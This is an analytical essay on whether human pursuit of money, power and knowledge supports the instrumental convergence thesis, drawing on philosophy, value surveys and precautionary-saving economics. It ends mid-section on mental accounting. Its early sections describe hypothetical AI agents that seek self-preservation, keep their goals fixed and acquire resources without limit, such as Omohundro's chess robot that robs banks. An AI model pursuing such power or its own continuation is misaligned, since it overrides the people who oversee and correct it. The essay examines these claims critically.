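# Human pursuit of money, power and knowledge as evidence for instrumental convergence

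## What does instrumental convergence claim, and what would human behaviour need to show?

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. The thesis comes from the study of artificial intelligence, where philosophers and computer scientists use it to predict how machines with unfamiliar aims might behave, but people are the most familiar test case. They want different things from life, yet many of them seek money, power, knowledge and allies. These are generic means, which are useful for many different ends. Whether this pattern supports the thesis depends on why people seek them, which is hard to infer from their behaviour alone.

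### Means and ends

*What is instrumental convergence?*, an introductory article on AI risk from AISafety.info, gives the simple example of someone who donates to an organisation that helps the poor. The donor's final goal is that people be better off, and giving is the instrumental goal, so a donor who learned that the money did no good would stop giving.

One way to find out what someone ultimately wants is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping others in need, which is good because it meets their needs. Meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing is simply good. Money seems unable to end such a chain, and Aristotle ruled out wealth as the highest good in *The Nicomachean Ethics* because it is merely useful for getting something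 else.

The other generic means are less clear-cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the philosopher William Frankena's long 1973 list of things he thought good in themselves. The list includes knowledge, friendship, power, reputation and esteem, but not wealth.

People can also want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. Something's intrinsic value to a person is the value they place on it beyond its usefulness for getting other things. For most of what people care about, the sensible question is how much of its value is intrinsic.

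### Where the thesis comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that attaining several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He proposed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. He also proposed a second thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both theses are right, an observer who doesn't know an agent's final goal can still guess something about what it will do to reach it.

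Bostrom credited the underlying idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2013) later gave the example, in *Rational agents have universal drives*, of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. Although its goal doesn't mention money, the robot will try to get some because money buys chess books and pays chess tutors. Omohundro expected it to go as far as robbing banks, since nothing in its goal counts against that.

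### What Bostrom says about people

Bostrom also considered humans, mainly to work out what qualifications the thesis needs. He observed that people usually seek enough resources to meet their basic biological needs, then keep acquiring far more. He attributed some of the excess to a desire for comfort and convenience, and a great deal of it to social motives, because wealth and its display bring status, mates, friends and influence. Less often, perhaps, people want extra resources to pay for altruistic projects or for expensive aims that have nothing to do with other people. Bostrom cited no studies for this ranking, though it is plausible as a sketch.

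Human behaviour is evidence for instrumental convergence only to the extent that people who seek the same means want them for different ends. Wealth is useful to both the philanthropist and the social climber, and AISafety.info notes that people who want many different things still converge on earning money or going to college. But if nearly everyone wants status, the common pursuit of money could result from that shared final goal rather than from money's usefulness for many different goals. Such a shared goal would fit Bostrom's own description of human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster within the space of all possible minds.

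Even if people accumulate mostly to impress and outdo each other, Bostrom thought it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence, a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human one, would stop at some modest level if it had no rivals. He argued that the value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them. Such a mind could use extra matter and energy to run faster, build backups or strengthen its defences, and it would need less effort to acquire each further unit as its technology improved. Even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to keep recounting the paperclips, provided this did not require giving up anything else it cared about.

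He also allowed for the reverse, that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into something they can use, may find that getting more is not worth it. This describes most people fairly well. When people stop accumulating therefore depends on how hard it is to get more and what they could do with it, so stopping at a modest amount does not refute the thesis.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

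Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals, and infers that agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the two claims. The first is that it would likely be instrumentally valuable for an agent to have power, technology, resources and so on. The second is that it will likely be instrumentally rational for the agent to pursue them.

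Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some of these things, but trivial on certain definitions. If "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then more of it is useful, but only in the sense that free birthday candles are useful. The second claim, which predicts behaviour, does not follow from the first. Gallow uses himself as an example. A billionaire's wealth might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try for it, because he does not value it more than the time it would take to get, and he might spend that time and fail.

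The reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* the worth of having the thing, *L* the extra loss if the attempt fails, *C* the cost of trying, and *A* the worth of the best alternative use of the same effort. Then the attempt is rational when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* > *A*.

The first claim is only that *V* > 0. A person can agree that *V* is enormous and still sensibly decide not to try, because *p* is tiny and *C* is twenty years of evenings. All of these quantities depend on what the person wants, including *C*, which is just what the person would rather avoid.

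People tend to forget that a means can help with a goal without being the best way to reach it. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with much on AI alignment, gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. That is better than not going, but someone else is selling a ticket for $400, so the usefulness of the expensive ticket gives no reason to expect anyone to buy it. Better alternatives are harder to find when the means is described more broadly. It is easy to think of a better plan than mining resources with pickaxes, but much harder to think of one that beats getting resources in some way. For people, "earn some money" is a broad strategy of this kind, while "get rich" is a narrow one with many alternatives.

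Other philosophers make the same distinction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts that it predicts much.

A survey finding that most people would like more money supports the claim that money is useful, which hardly anyone disputes. Support for the claim about pursuit has to come from what people give up to get money, such as hours, leisure, safety and time with their families.

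### Four tests

Even costly pursuit leaves open whether a person wants the thing as a means. Four questions about behaviour help to settle that.

**Does the pursuit stop when the thing is no longer useful?** The prisoner in *Theorizing about desire* (2008), a philosophy blog post, wants a hacksaw so that he can break out. If he gets the hacksaw but it won't cut the bars, he has nothing he really wanted. Psychologists run a laboratory version of this test called outcome devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food. Before testing, they let each mouse feed for 45 minutes, once on the flavour it had worked for and once on a different flavour. They then counted how often it pressed the lever when pressing no longer produced food. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up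 on the flavour they had worked for, which suggests that they had been pressing in order to get it.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters can mistake a planned action for a habit if they fail to make its outcome properly worthless. Studies of the rich face the same problem. A millionaire who keeps working may seem to have lost sight of what money is for, but the money may still have uses that an outsider overlooks, such as providing for heirs or protecting against a bad decade. Showing that money has really stopped being useful to someone takes a good deal of information about their circumstances.

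**Will people give up something else they want for it, even when it is useless?** This is stronger evidence than persistence alone, because it is hard to make a sacrifice absent-mindedly. Knowledge is a clear case. Bostrom notes that in formal models of decision, information that will never affect any decision is worth nothing. Someone who gives something up for it anyway is either mistaken about its uses or values knowing for its own sake. The philosopher G. E. Moore similarly proposed finding what is good in itself by asking what would still be good if it existed in complete isolation. How much a person will give up for a useless thing also gives a rough size for the intrinsic part of a mixed desire like the father's.

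**Does demand change with the person's aims?** People who want something as a means should want more of it when they take up an aim that requires more. This is hard to test with means that serve many aims. If money serves nearly every aim, demand for it will survive any ordinary change of aims. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that demand will persist across people with very different aims, but it would also persist if everybody simply liked money. The two explanations differ in how much money they predict people will seek. If money is a means, somebody saving for a house should ease off after buying it, unless they have taken up another expensive aim, and a person with cheap tastes should give up less for a pay rise than a person with costly ones. If the amount people seek bears no relation to what they mean to do with it, the case for treating it as a means is much weaker.

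**Do people treat equivalent forms as interchangeable?** If the prisoner finds the door unlocked and walks out without a hacksaw, he has everything he wanted. Someone who wants a thing purely as a means has no reason to prefer it to an equally good means. Money is a natural test case because a dollar of wages and a dollar from an aunt buy the same loaf, a property economists call fungibility. People who treat the two dollars differently may care about the form itself, or they may have found a use for the distinction, such as keeping the rent money out of reach. Their behaviour therefore counts against planning only if such a use doesn't explain it.

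### Planning, evolved drives and habits

Three different causes can lead a person to pursue the same thing, and an observer often cannot tell from the behaviour which one is responsible.

The first is means-end planning, where a person chooses an action because they expect it to bring about a goal. Plane passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, but Arbital's entry parodies an observer who sees that everyone on board has a ticket and concludes that passengers must have an independent urge to buy them. Bostrom made a similar point against Omohundro's word "drive", which he thought suggested a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals, but people wouldn't normally call it a drive.

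Habit is another possible explanation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe habits as the product of repeating an action in specific and stable contexts. Habits save mental effort and can persist after the action has lost its point, so a retired shopkeeper who still haggles over pennies may be neither planning nor greedy. How much human behaviour is habitual is less certain than everyday use of the word suggests. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016 with tasks modelled on rodent studies, that failed to make people's responses more habitual through repetition. Laboratory training is short compared with a working life, so these failures don't show that forty years of earning leaves no habit behind, but they do make habit a poor default explanation.

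The remaining cause is an evolved drive, a motive that natural selection has shaped and that people act on without calculating what it is for. Arbital's example is curiosity. An agent that cared only about making paperclips would decide whether to learn a fact by calculating how much it would help make paperclips, whereas people are often curious about things that will never be useful to them.

The first two tests mostly separate planning from the other causes, because a planner stops pursuing something useless and won't give anything up to get it. Distinguishing a drive from a habit takes a further test. Habits depend on familiar settings, so one can move the person to a new setting and require them to give up something new to get the same thing. Only someone with a drive should still be willing to do so.

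In its usual form, the thesis is about planning. Bostrom's agents pursue similar intermediate goals "because they have instrumental reasons to do so", and he expected the prediction to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to recognise those reasons. A planner pursues a means only while it serves the goal, whereas a drive can persist when it no longer helps. A strong chess program usually protects its pawns, and an observer might credit it with an instinct to do so, but it will give up a pawn if that leads to checkmate. If people pursue money or influence in this way, their behaviour is direct evidence for the thesis. If they do so out of an evolved drive, the evidence is less direct. Natural selection may have given people a taste for something because it helped their ancestors with many different problems, which would be a reason to think it widely useful,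 but a planner without that taste might not pursue it.

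## Do people everywhere want money, power and influence?

Economics textbooks usually teach that human wants are unlimited, so people always want more than they have. If this were true of everyone, it would give the human case for instrumental convergence a simple starting point, because people with very different aims would all keep wanting more money. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno looked for evidence of the textbook claim, found little, and decided to ask people about their wants.

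### How much money people want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, surveyed 7,860 people in 42 community samples across six continents. They asked each person to imagine an "absolutely ideal life" and choose how much money they would want in it. They framed the choice as a lottery because people might have asked for less if they pictured having to earn the money. The eight prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, all with the same odds (*Who wants to be a billionaire*, Cosmos magazine). The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time (Bain, *Is modern economics built on a lie?*).

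In 86% of the countries, most people thought they could have their ideal life with $10 million or less to last a lifetime. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reported that about half of people in Argentina, India and Russia would settle for roughly $1 million or less, while most Americans wanted about $100 million or more.

Depending on the country, between 8% and 39% of people wanted as much money as they could get. They tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that were more collectivist and more accepting of differences in power. China was an exception, with few such people despite fitting both descriptions, according to *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, Bath Spa University's press release about the study. A country's level of economic development made no difference, so neither poverty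 nor wealth seems to explain why some people set no limit.

The lottery makes the modest answers surprising. Someone who picked $10 million turned down ten thousand times as much, at the same odds and for no extra effort. If extra money can only help, the larger prize can't be worse, since the winner could give the surplus away. Some people may have taken the question literally and picked the amount their ideal life would cost. Others may disapprove of great wealth, or expect it to make them unhappy. Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel found some evidence for the last explanation in *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, which reports five studies in which 1,504 people imagined lottery wins of different sizes. Expected happiness peaked at a win of about £10 million. Gallow would not try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take, whereas these participants expected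 too much money to make them less happy even if it arrived overnight.

Still, "limited" is an odd word for sums this large. Someone who earns $60,000 a year for 45 years makes $2.7 million, so $10 million is nearly four working lives' pay. Someone earning $5,000 a year would need 200 years to earn $1 million. Most people who chose these amounts were presumably asking for far more money than they would otherwise ever have. The prizes were also too far apart to tell whether a person who chose $10 million would have been happy with $4 million.

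Economists who objected to the study pointed to earlier work by the economist Richard Easterlin, based on a US survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. Interviewers showed people a list of ten goods, including a vacation home, a second car and travel, and asked which they wanted and which they had. Easterlin concluded that wants rise with income, so people stay about two goods short however much they earn. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, argued that this result depended on highly selective subsets of the data. When they analysed all 11,865 respondents, they found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants and that people with higher incomes had fewer on average.

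A third is probably too high, because a person who owned all ten goods and wanted a yacht would count as satisfied. Reviewers raised the same problem. Bain replied that nobody had held the short list against Easterlin, which is fair but doesn't solve the problem. A better reply is that the same survey also asked whether people wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, and only about half wanted either. That share grew between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the wish for wealth seems to depend partly on when people live.

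### Where money and power rank among people's goals

People can want money and still care about other things much more. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how people in 63 nations rated values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). They grouped the values into ten types. The table gives the average ratings, adjusted for national differences in how people use the scale, from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations.

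| Type of value | Average rating | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | being helpful, honest, loyal |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | freedom, curiosity, choosing one's own goals |
| Universalism | 4.42 | equality, social justice, wisdom |
| Security | 4.38 | family security, social order |
| Conformity | 4.19 | politeness, obedience |
| Achievement | 3.85 | being successful, ambitious, influential |
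| Hedonism | 3.73 | pleasure, enjoying life |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | excitement, a varied life |
| Tradition | 2.85 | devoutness, humility |
| Power | 2.35 | wealth, authority, social power |

Power, which includes wealth, came last among the values people rated. It also came last among about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. The order of the other values was similar almost everywhere, but people in the black African samples and a few others rated conformity highest. Influence ranked above wealth and authority because it counts as part of achievement, and curiosity belongs to one of the highest-rated types of value.

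Schwartz and Bardi's ranking is poor evidence of how hard people pursue money and power, because they asked about guiding principles, which comes close to asking for final goals. A mother who works two jobs to keep her children safe could give family security a 7 and wealth a 1 without contradicting herself. Most people would probably rate wealth low whether they wanted it as a means or hardly wanted it at all.

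Schwartz and Bardi offer a different explanation. Groups depend on cooperation, and pursuing power often involves harming or exploiting others, so people raising children have good reason to discourage the pursuit of power. If that is right, people may also have learned to play down such ambitions in front of a researcher. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who like to present themselves well don't report different values from anyone else. They also cite studies from many countries in which reported values were related to behaviour, including voting and choice of occupation. These findings are good evidence that the answers capture real differences between people, but weaker evidence of how much people value power on average, because the same differences would appear if everyone understated their interest in power equally.

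In *The Structure of Goal Contents Across 15 Cultures*, Grouzet, Kasser and colleagues (2005) asked 1,854 undergraduates to rate the importance of 57 possible goals. They sorted the goals into 11 kinds and arranged these in a circle, with goals that people tend to see as compatible close together and goals that people see as conflicting on opposite sides. Financial success sat near popularity and an attractive image, and this group conflicted with goals such as close relationships and self-acceptance in all 15 cultures. This is awkward for the instrumental convergence thesis, because if money served every aim equally well, wanting it should not go with any aims in particular. The students who cared most about money seem to have been those with aims that money serves especially well, or perhaps those who wanted to be admired.

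In the poorer countries, financial success sat 81 degrees from close relationships on the circle, compared with 108 degrees in the richer countries. Grouzet and colleagues suggest that students in poorer countries may want money to look after the people they love, while in richer countries money more often buys status and inessential pleasures. They advise caution because they compared only 15 groups of students. If the difference is real, it is a small example of convergence, because people would be seeking the same means for different ends.

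Grouzet and colleagues studied how goals relate to each other, so their results don't show how much students wanted each one. An entry in the World Database of Happiness gives average ratings from the United States and Romania for a similar set of goals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Financial success scored 3.67 in the United States and 3.96 in Romania. Good relationships scored higher, at 4.63 and 4.29, but Americans rated financial success about as highly as making the world a better place.

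Social status follows much the same pattern. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 15,915 people, some between 2016 and 2019 and the rest in 2020. Participants used a 7-point scale to rate their agreement with statements, including one about status that read "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position." In the earlier wave, status averaged 4.60, a little above the midpoint, and care for family averaged 5.66. Family care scored higher than status in every country in both waves, and the gap in the earlier wave ranged from about 0.4 points in Uganda to 2.4 in Spain.

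Many participants were students or paid online workers, and the average age in the earlier wave was 24, so the national figures are rough. The American average for status fell from 4.37 to 3.70 between the waves, which could be because of the pandemic or because different people were surveyed. The status questions are also mostly about being respected and not losing one's position, so they are weak evidence of how much people want to give orders. Pick and colleagues treat status as a basic evolved motive, but these averages can't show whether it is one.

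### What people give up for money and schooling

Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, so behaviour is a useful check on what people say. People make large sacrifices for money in countries with very different religions and politics. Migrants spend years away from their children to earn higher wages abroad, and many send a good part of their pay home. Poor parents pay school fees from very small incomes, partly because schooling leads to better jobs.

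People also stop well short of getting as much money or knowledge as they could. Hourly pay in rich countries has risen enormously since the late nineteenth century, but workers have taken part of the gain as free time by working far fewer hours a year. Bulgarians can move freely to Germany, where wages are much higher, but most stay in Bulgaria. Most students leave education when they could still learn a great deal more. These are imperfect measures of what people want, because employers and governments influence working hours and the law requires children to attend school. But they fit the surveys better than they fit the textbook claim.

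### Wanting some and wanting as much as possible

Some people do seem to want more money however much they have. In 2005 an investment firm, PNC Advisors, asked several hundred wealthy people how much they would need to feel financially secure. *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019) reports that they usually named about double what they had. Those with at least $10 million gave a median of $18.1 million. However, people content with a modest amount rarely end up with $10 million, so a survey of the rich will tend to miss them.

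The evidence therefore suggests that nearly everyone wants some money, power or influence, at least in the societies that researchers have surveyed, though some foraging societies actively prevent their members from accumulating wealth. Only a minority of people want these things without limit, even when the extra money is free and imaginary.

The instrumental convergence thesis is consistent with both kinds of answer. People who want money as a means should stop wanting more once they can pay for their aims. Those who set no limit may have aims that more money would always help them achieve, such as ending poverty or being richer than everyone else. The survey can't distinguish between these two aims, since people with either one would choose the $100 billion.

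## Why would a person with many different aims want money?

Most people put some money aside before they know what it will pay for. This is harder to explain than saving for a bicycle, because the saver goes without something today and can't say what they will get for it. Economists explain such saving by people's uncertainty about what they will want, what they will earn and what their other assets will be worth.

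### Keeping options open

The economist David Kreps studied how people choose between menus, which are sets of options from which they will later pick one. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), he considered people who think a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and who may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Such people have a preference for flexibility. He proved that if they also meet a further consistency condition, they choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

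Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, writes Kreps's formula for the value of a menu *A* as

*V*(*A*) = Σₛ *π*(*s*) × maxₓ *u*ₛ(*x*).

Here *s* is a taste the person might turn out to have, *π*(*s*) is its probability, and *u*ₛ(*x*) is what item *x* would be worth to someone with that taste. A menu's value is the worth of its best item for each possible taste, multiplied by that taste's probability and summed over all tastes.

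Suppose that tomorrow a woman will want either a medicine or a train ticket, with equal odds. Both cost the same. The one she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 2. If she buys either one today, its expected value to her is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. If she instead keeps enough cash to buy one tomorrow, she can get whichever she wants, so the cash is worth 10. She should therefore prefer the cash to either item today, even if she doesn't value cash for its own sake.

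This advantage of cash shrinks as she becomes surer of what she will want. If the odds of wanting the medicine were 90%, buying it today would be worth 9.2, and cash only 0.8 more. A person with many different aims therefore gains the most from flexibility. Cash also has to be easy to spend. At the original odds, if the trouble of finding an open shop tomorrow took more than 4 off the value of cash, she would do better to buy one of the items today.

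The formula for one uncertain person also works for a group if *s* is a person's actual taste and *π*(*s*) is the share of people who have it. If half of a village wants the medicine and half wants the ticket, a charity that gives everyone medicine provides an average benefit of 6, while one that gives everyone enough cash to buy either one provides 10. An outsider who knows nothing about any particular villager can still predict that they would rather have the cash, which is the instrumental convergence thesis on a small scale.

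An extra option is worth nothing to a person who would never choose it, whatever their tastes turned out to be. Flexibility is therefore a reason to want only enough money for the things one might come to want. This fits Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey, in which most people chose large but limited sums. It does not explain the pursuit of more wealth than a person could ever use.

Sadowski points out that Kreps's formula cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strong it would be, so a person's choice to hold cash is limited evidence about their aims. Suppose the woman is 80% sure that she will want the medicine, which would then be worth 6.25 to her and the ticket 1.25. If she wants the ticket instead, it would be worth 25 and the medicine 5. She would still value the medicine at 6, the ticket at 6 and the cash at 10, as before. Sadowski proved that an observer can recover her beliefs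 if news that arrives before she chooses, such as the first signs of a fever, changes her ranking of the menus enough.

### Saving against bad luck

Money is useful even to someone whose tastes never change, because their income might. Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because their future income or needs are uncertain. The economist Hayne Leland showed in 1968 that disliking risk is not enough to make people save more when their income becomes less certain.

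Let *u*(*c*) be what spending an amount *c* is worth to a person. The slope of *u*, which economists call marginal utility, is the worth of one more unit of spending. For people who dislike risk, marginal utility falls as spending rises, so an extra $100 matters less to them when they are rich. Leland's further condition is that marginal utility falls quickly at low levels of spending and slowly at high ones, meaning the third derivative of *u* is positive. The economist Miles Kimball named this "prudence" in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1989), using the word for the tendency to prepare for uncertainty, as opposed to merely disliking it.

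Take someone who lives for two periods and whose utility in each is the logarithm of what they spend. They earn no interest and care equally about both periods. With an income of 100 now and 100 later, they would save nothing. Now suppose that the later income will be either 50 or 150, with equal odds, so that the average is still 100. One more unit of spending now is worth 1/100, or 0.010. One more unit later is worth 1/50 = 0.020 after bad luck and 1/150 ≈ 0.007 after good luck, which averages about 0.013. A unit kept for later is worth a third more than a unit spent now, so the person should save. They should continue until the two are equal, which means finding the amount *s* for which

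1/(100 − *s*) = ½ × 1/(50 + *s*) + ½ × 1/(150 + *s*).

This simplifies to *s*² + 100*s* − 1250 = 0, whose positive solution is about 11.2. The person saves as much as they would with a certain later income of about 77.5. Kimball calls the difference between 100 and that figure the equivalent precautionary premium.

The result is different if utility is quadratic, for example 200*c* − *c*²/2. Marginal utility is then 200 − *c*, a straight line. It is 100 now, and later it will be 150 after bad luck or 50 after good luck, so its average later is also 100. The person gains nothing by moving money from now to later, so they save nothing. They still dislike the risk, and would accept a certain later income of about 88 to avoid it, but it doesn't lead them to build up a reserve. So uncertainty does not give every possible agent a reason to hold more money. Whether it does depends on what the agent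 cares about, which here means how its utility changes with spending.

Even a person with quadratic utility, who is not prudent in the economic sense, would save against some risks. Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, note that unemployment, illness and accidents can only make people poorer. In their example, such a person earns 20 in each of two periods but has a 50% chance of losing the second 20. They save 5, because the risk lowers their expected income. With risks of this kind, prudence affects how much people save but not whether they save.

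A model with only two periods can't show how much wealth people would build up over many years. Carroll and Kimball (2006), in *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, describe a model in which workers earn a steady wage but always risk losing it for good. The workers are impatient, so without that risk they would spend more than they could sustain. The risk makes them hold back, and the poorer they are, the more they hold back. At some level of wealth, caution and impatience balance. Workers with less than this spend less than their income, so their savings grow, while those with more spend more than their income, so their savings shrink. Workers therefore build up their reserve, which economists call a buffer stock, only until it reaches this target.

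### Giving up interest for cash

People keep part of their wealth in cash even though bonds and shares usually pay more. John Maynard Keynes called this wish to hold cash liquidity preference. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he argued that people want cash for everyday purchases, for sudden expenses and unforeseen bargains, and for speculation, when they expect investments to lose value.

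The speculative motive is the least familiar. A bond that pays 5 a year forever sells for 100 when the interest rate is 5%. If the rate rises to 6%, the bond's price falls to about 83, so its owner loses about 17 while earning 5 in interest. Even a rise to about 5.3% cancels the year's interest. Anyone who expects such a rise is better off holding cash until it has happened.

Many people hold both cash and bonds. James Tobin pointed out in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* (1958) that Keynes's speculators should hold only one or the other, depending on which way they expect interest rates to move. Tobin considered someone who has no idea whether bond prices will rise or fall. Suppose they have $10,000, and bonds return 5% on average but typically end the year 10 percentage points above or below that. If they buy only bonds, they can expect to earn $500, give or take $1,000.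 If they keep half in cash, they can expect $250, give or take $500. They give up $250 a year in expected earnings to halve their risk, and people who dislike risk more will give up more.

Tobin's argument better explains why people want safe assets than why they want cash, since an insured savings account is just as safe and pays some interest. But anyone who holds ready money despite its lower return is sacrificing income for it.

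### How much of people's wealth is a reserve?

In 1995 and 1998, interviewers for the Survey of Consumer Finances, a large survey of American households, asked how much savings each family needed for emergencies and other unexpected things. Kennickell and Lusardi (2005), in *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive*, found that almost every household wanted some reserve, but usually a small one. The median was 14% of a normal year's income. In dollars, the median was $5,000 among working-age people who didn't own a business, $7,600 for households headed by someone 62 or older, and $10,000 for business owners. The latter two groups made up about a third of households but wanted 65% of all the precautionary savings that people said they wanted.

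The desired reserves totaled 8% of household wealth, or 20% of financial wealth. Kennickell and Lusardi concluded that quadratic utility describes people badly, because someone with quadratic utility would want no reserve. Ventura and Horioka's example weakens this inference, because emergencies are losses and a person with quadratic utility would save against those too. The 8% also leaves out money people might want for an unexpected opportunity, since the interviewers asked about emergencies.

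Other estimates are much higher. In *How Important is Precautionary Saving?*, Carroll and Samwick (1995) calculated how much wealth American households would have if all of them were as certain of their incomes as the most secure group. They attributed 39% to 46% of wealth to differences in income uncertainty. A study of Italian households attributed only a few percent of wealth to precautionary saving. Carroll and Kimball think differences in behavior between the populations can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

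Much of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Researchers usually compare the wealth of people in risky and safe jobs, but cautious people may choose safe jobs and also save more, which makes the effect of risk look too small. Business owners face high risks and own a lot, but they may be saving for retirement or to leave the business to their children. Hurst, Kennickell and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners*, found that combining them with everyone else inflates the estimate, and that the precautionary share is below 10% for both groups. Families and unemployment benefits also provide insurance, so some people who face high risks need little savings of their own.

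Simulation estimates of how much wealth people hold as a precaution depend heavily on how researchers model fluctuations in earnings. Cheng and Toda (2026), in *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?*, studied the earnings of 4,683 American men. They chose the parameters of one earnings model in different ways that matched the main statistics about equally well. The average wealth these versions predicted differed by a factor of about three, although people's preferences and the interest rate were the same. A simulation that attributes half of all wealth to precaution may therefore fit the data no better than one that attributes far less to it.

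Borella, De Nardi and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Households Save and Work?*, estimated a more detailed model using data on Americans born between 1941 and 1945. In their simulations, total wealth fell by 10.4% without the risk of wage changes, by 13.1% without medical expenses, and by 23.8% without the wish to leave an inheritance. The effect of wage risk is smaller than in similar models, partly because couples in this one can also respond to a pay cut by working more. They cite an estimate that extra work by family members offsets about 64% of wage shocks. In a February 2026 revision, Borella, De Nardi and colleagues (2026) again concluded that saving against wage risk is smaller than in models without this response.

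They also removed every reason to save except retirement and not knowing how long one will live. Wealth then fell by 56.9%, well above the 47.3% sum of the three separate reductions. The extra reduction makes sense if the same savings serve several purposes. A couple who no longer worry about medical bills will keep much of their money because it also protects them against a pay cut and can go to their children. Asking what share of wealth is precautionary assumes that each dollar has one purpose. If money is useful for many ends, most dollars will have several purposes, so some of the disagreement over the precautionary share may be about a question with no right answer.

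### Which uncertainties do people save against?

The best evidence that people save because their incomes are uncertain comes from German reunification. Carroll and Kimball describe a study by Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln, who compared East German civil servants with other East Germans. Before the Berlin Wall fell, the two groups had similarly predictable incomes. Afterwards the civil servants kept secure jobs under the new government, while most other East Germans' incomes became much less certain. Saving rates rose sharply among the others but not among the civil servants. West Germans in safe and risky jobs saved at much the same rate, probably because they had been freer to choose jobs that suited their attitude to risk.

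American data are less clear. *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth*, based on a survey that follows the same families for years, reports that people with less certain incomes have more wealth and that most people keep a buffer stock of savings for most of their working lives. Kennickell and Lusardi also found that people wanted larger reserves if they lived in states with high unemployment. But *The surprisingly low importance of income uncertainty for precaution* (Fulford 2014) used the same survey question about emergencies and found that people who were less sure of their income did not want a larger reserve or hold more in easily accessible savings. The same was true of people in occupations with more volatile pay, and few people mentioned unemployment as a reason to save.

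East Germans lived through a sudden and obvious change, whereas Americans may not notice, or may misjudge, the differences in risk between one job and another. *Subjective Uncertainty and the Marginal Propensity to Consume* (Koşar and Melcangi, 2025) uses a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which workers estimate the chances that their pay will rise or fall by various amounts. In standard models, the least certain workers build up much more wealth than others, but in the survey uncertainty and wealth were only weakly related. The least certain workers also tended to be too optimistic about their future pay, and the paper's April 2026 revision shows that standard models fit the data much better once they include such mistakes. If this explanation is right, many of these workers have saved too little by their own standards, so their small reserves are not good evidence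 that money is of little use to them.

Fulford found that people worry much more about unexpected expenses than about losing income. Fulford and Low (2024), in *Expense shocks matter*, surveyed households and found that unexpected expenses were at least as frequent and as large as drops in income. Expenses that cost more than 80% of a household's income were several times as common as equally large drops. People who save for these expenses can be fairly sure that something will go wrong without knowing whether it will be the car, the roof or a tooth, and money will pay for any of them.

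## Do people treat every dollar alike?

Money is useful for many ends only if people treat it as fungible and are willing to spend the same savings on a car repair, a new roof or a dentist, whichever comes up. Yet a couple may leave their holiday fund untouched while they pay interest on a credit card.

### Mental accounts

The economist Richard Thaler called this sort of behaviour mental accounting. People sort and track money in their heads, labelling it by where it came from or what it is for, and they set separate budgets for things like food and entertainment. They also open a mental account when they pay for something, close it when they have had the benefit, and hate closing it at a loss. In one of Thaler's examples, a man pays a tennis club's membership fee, develops tennis elbow and goes on playing in agony so as not to waste the money, even though the fee is gone whether he plays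 or not.

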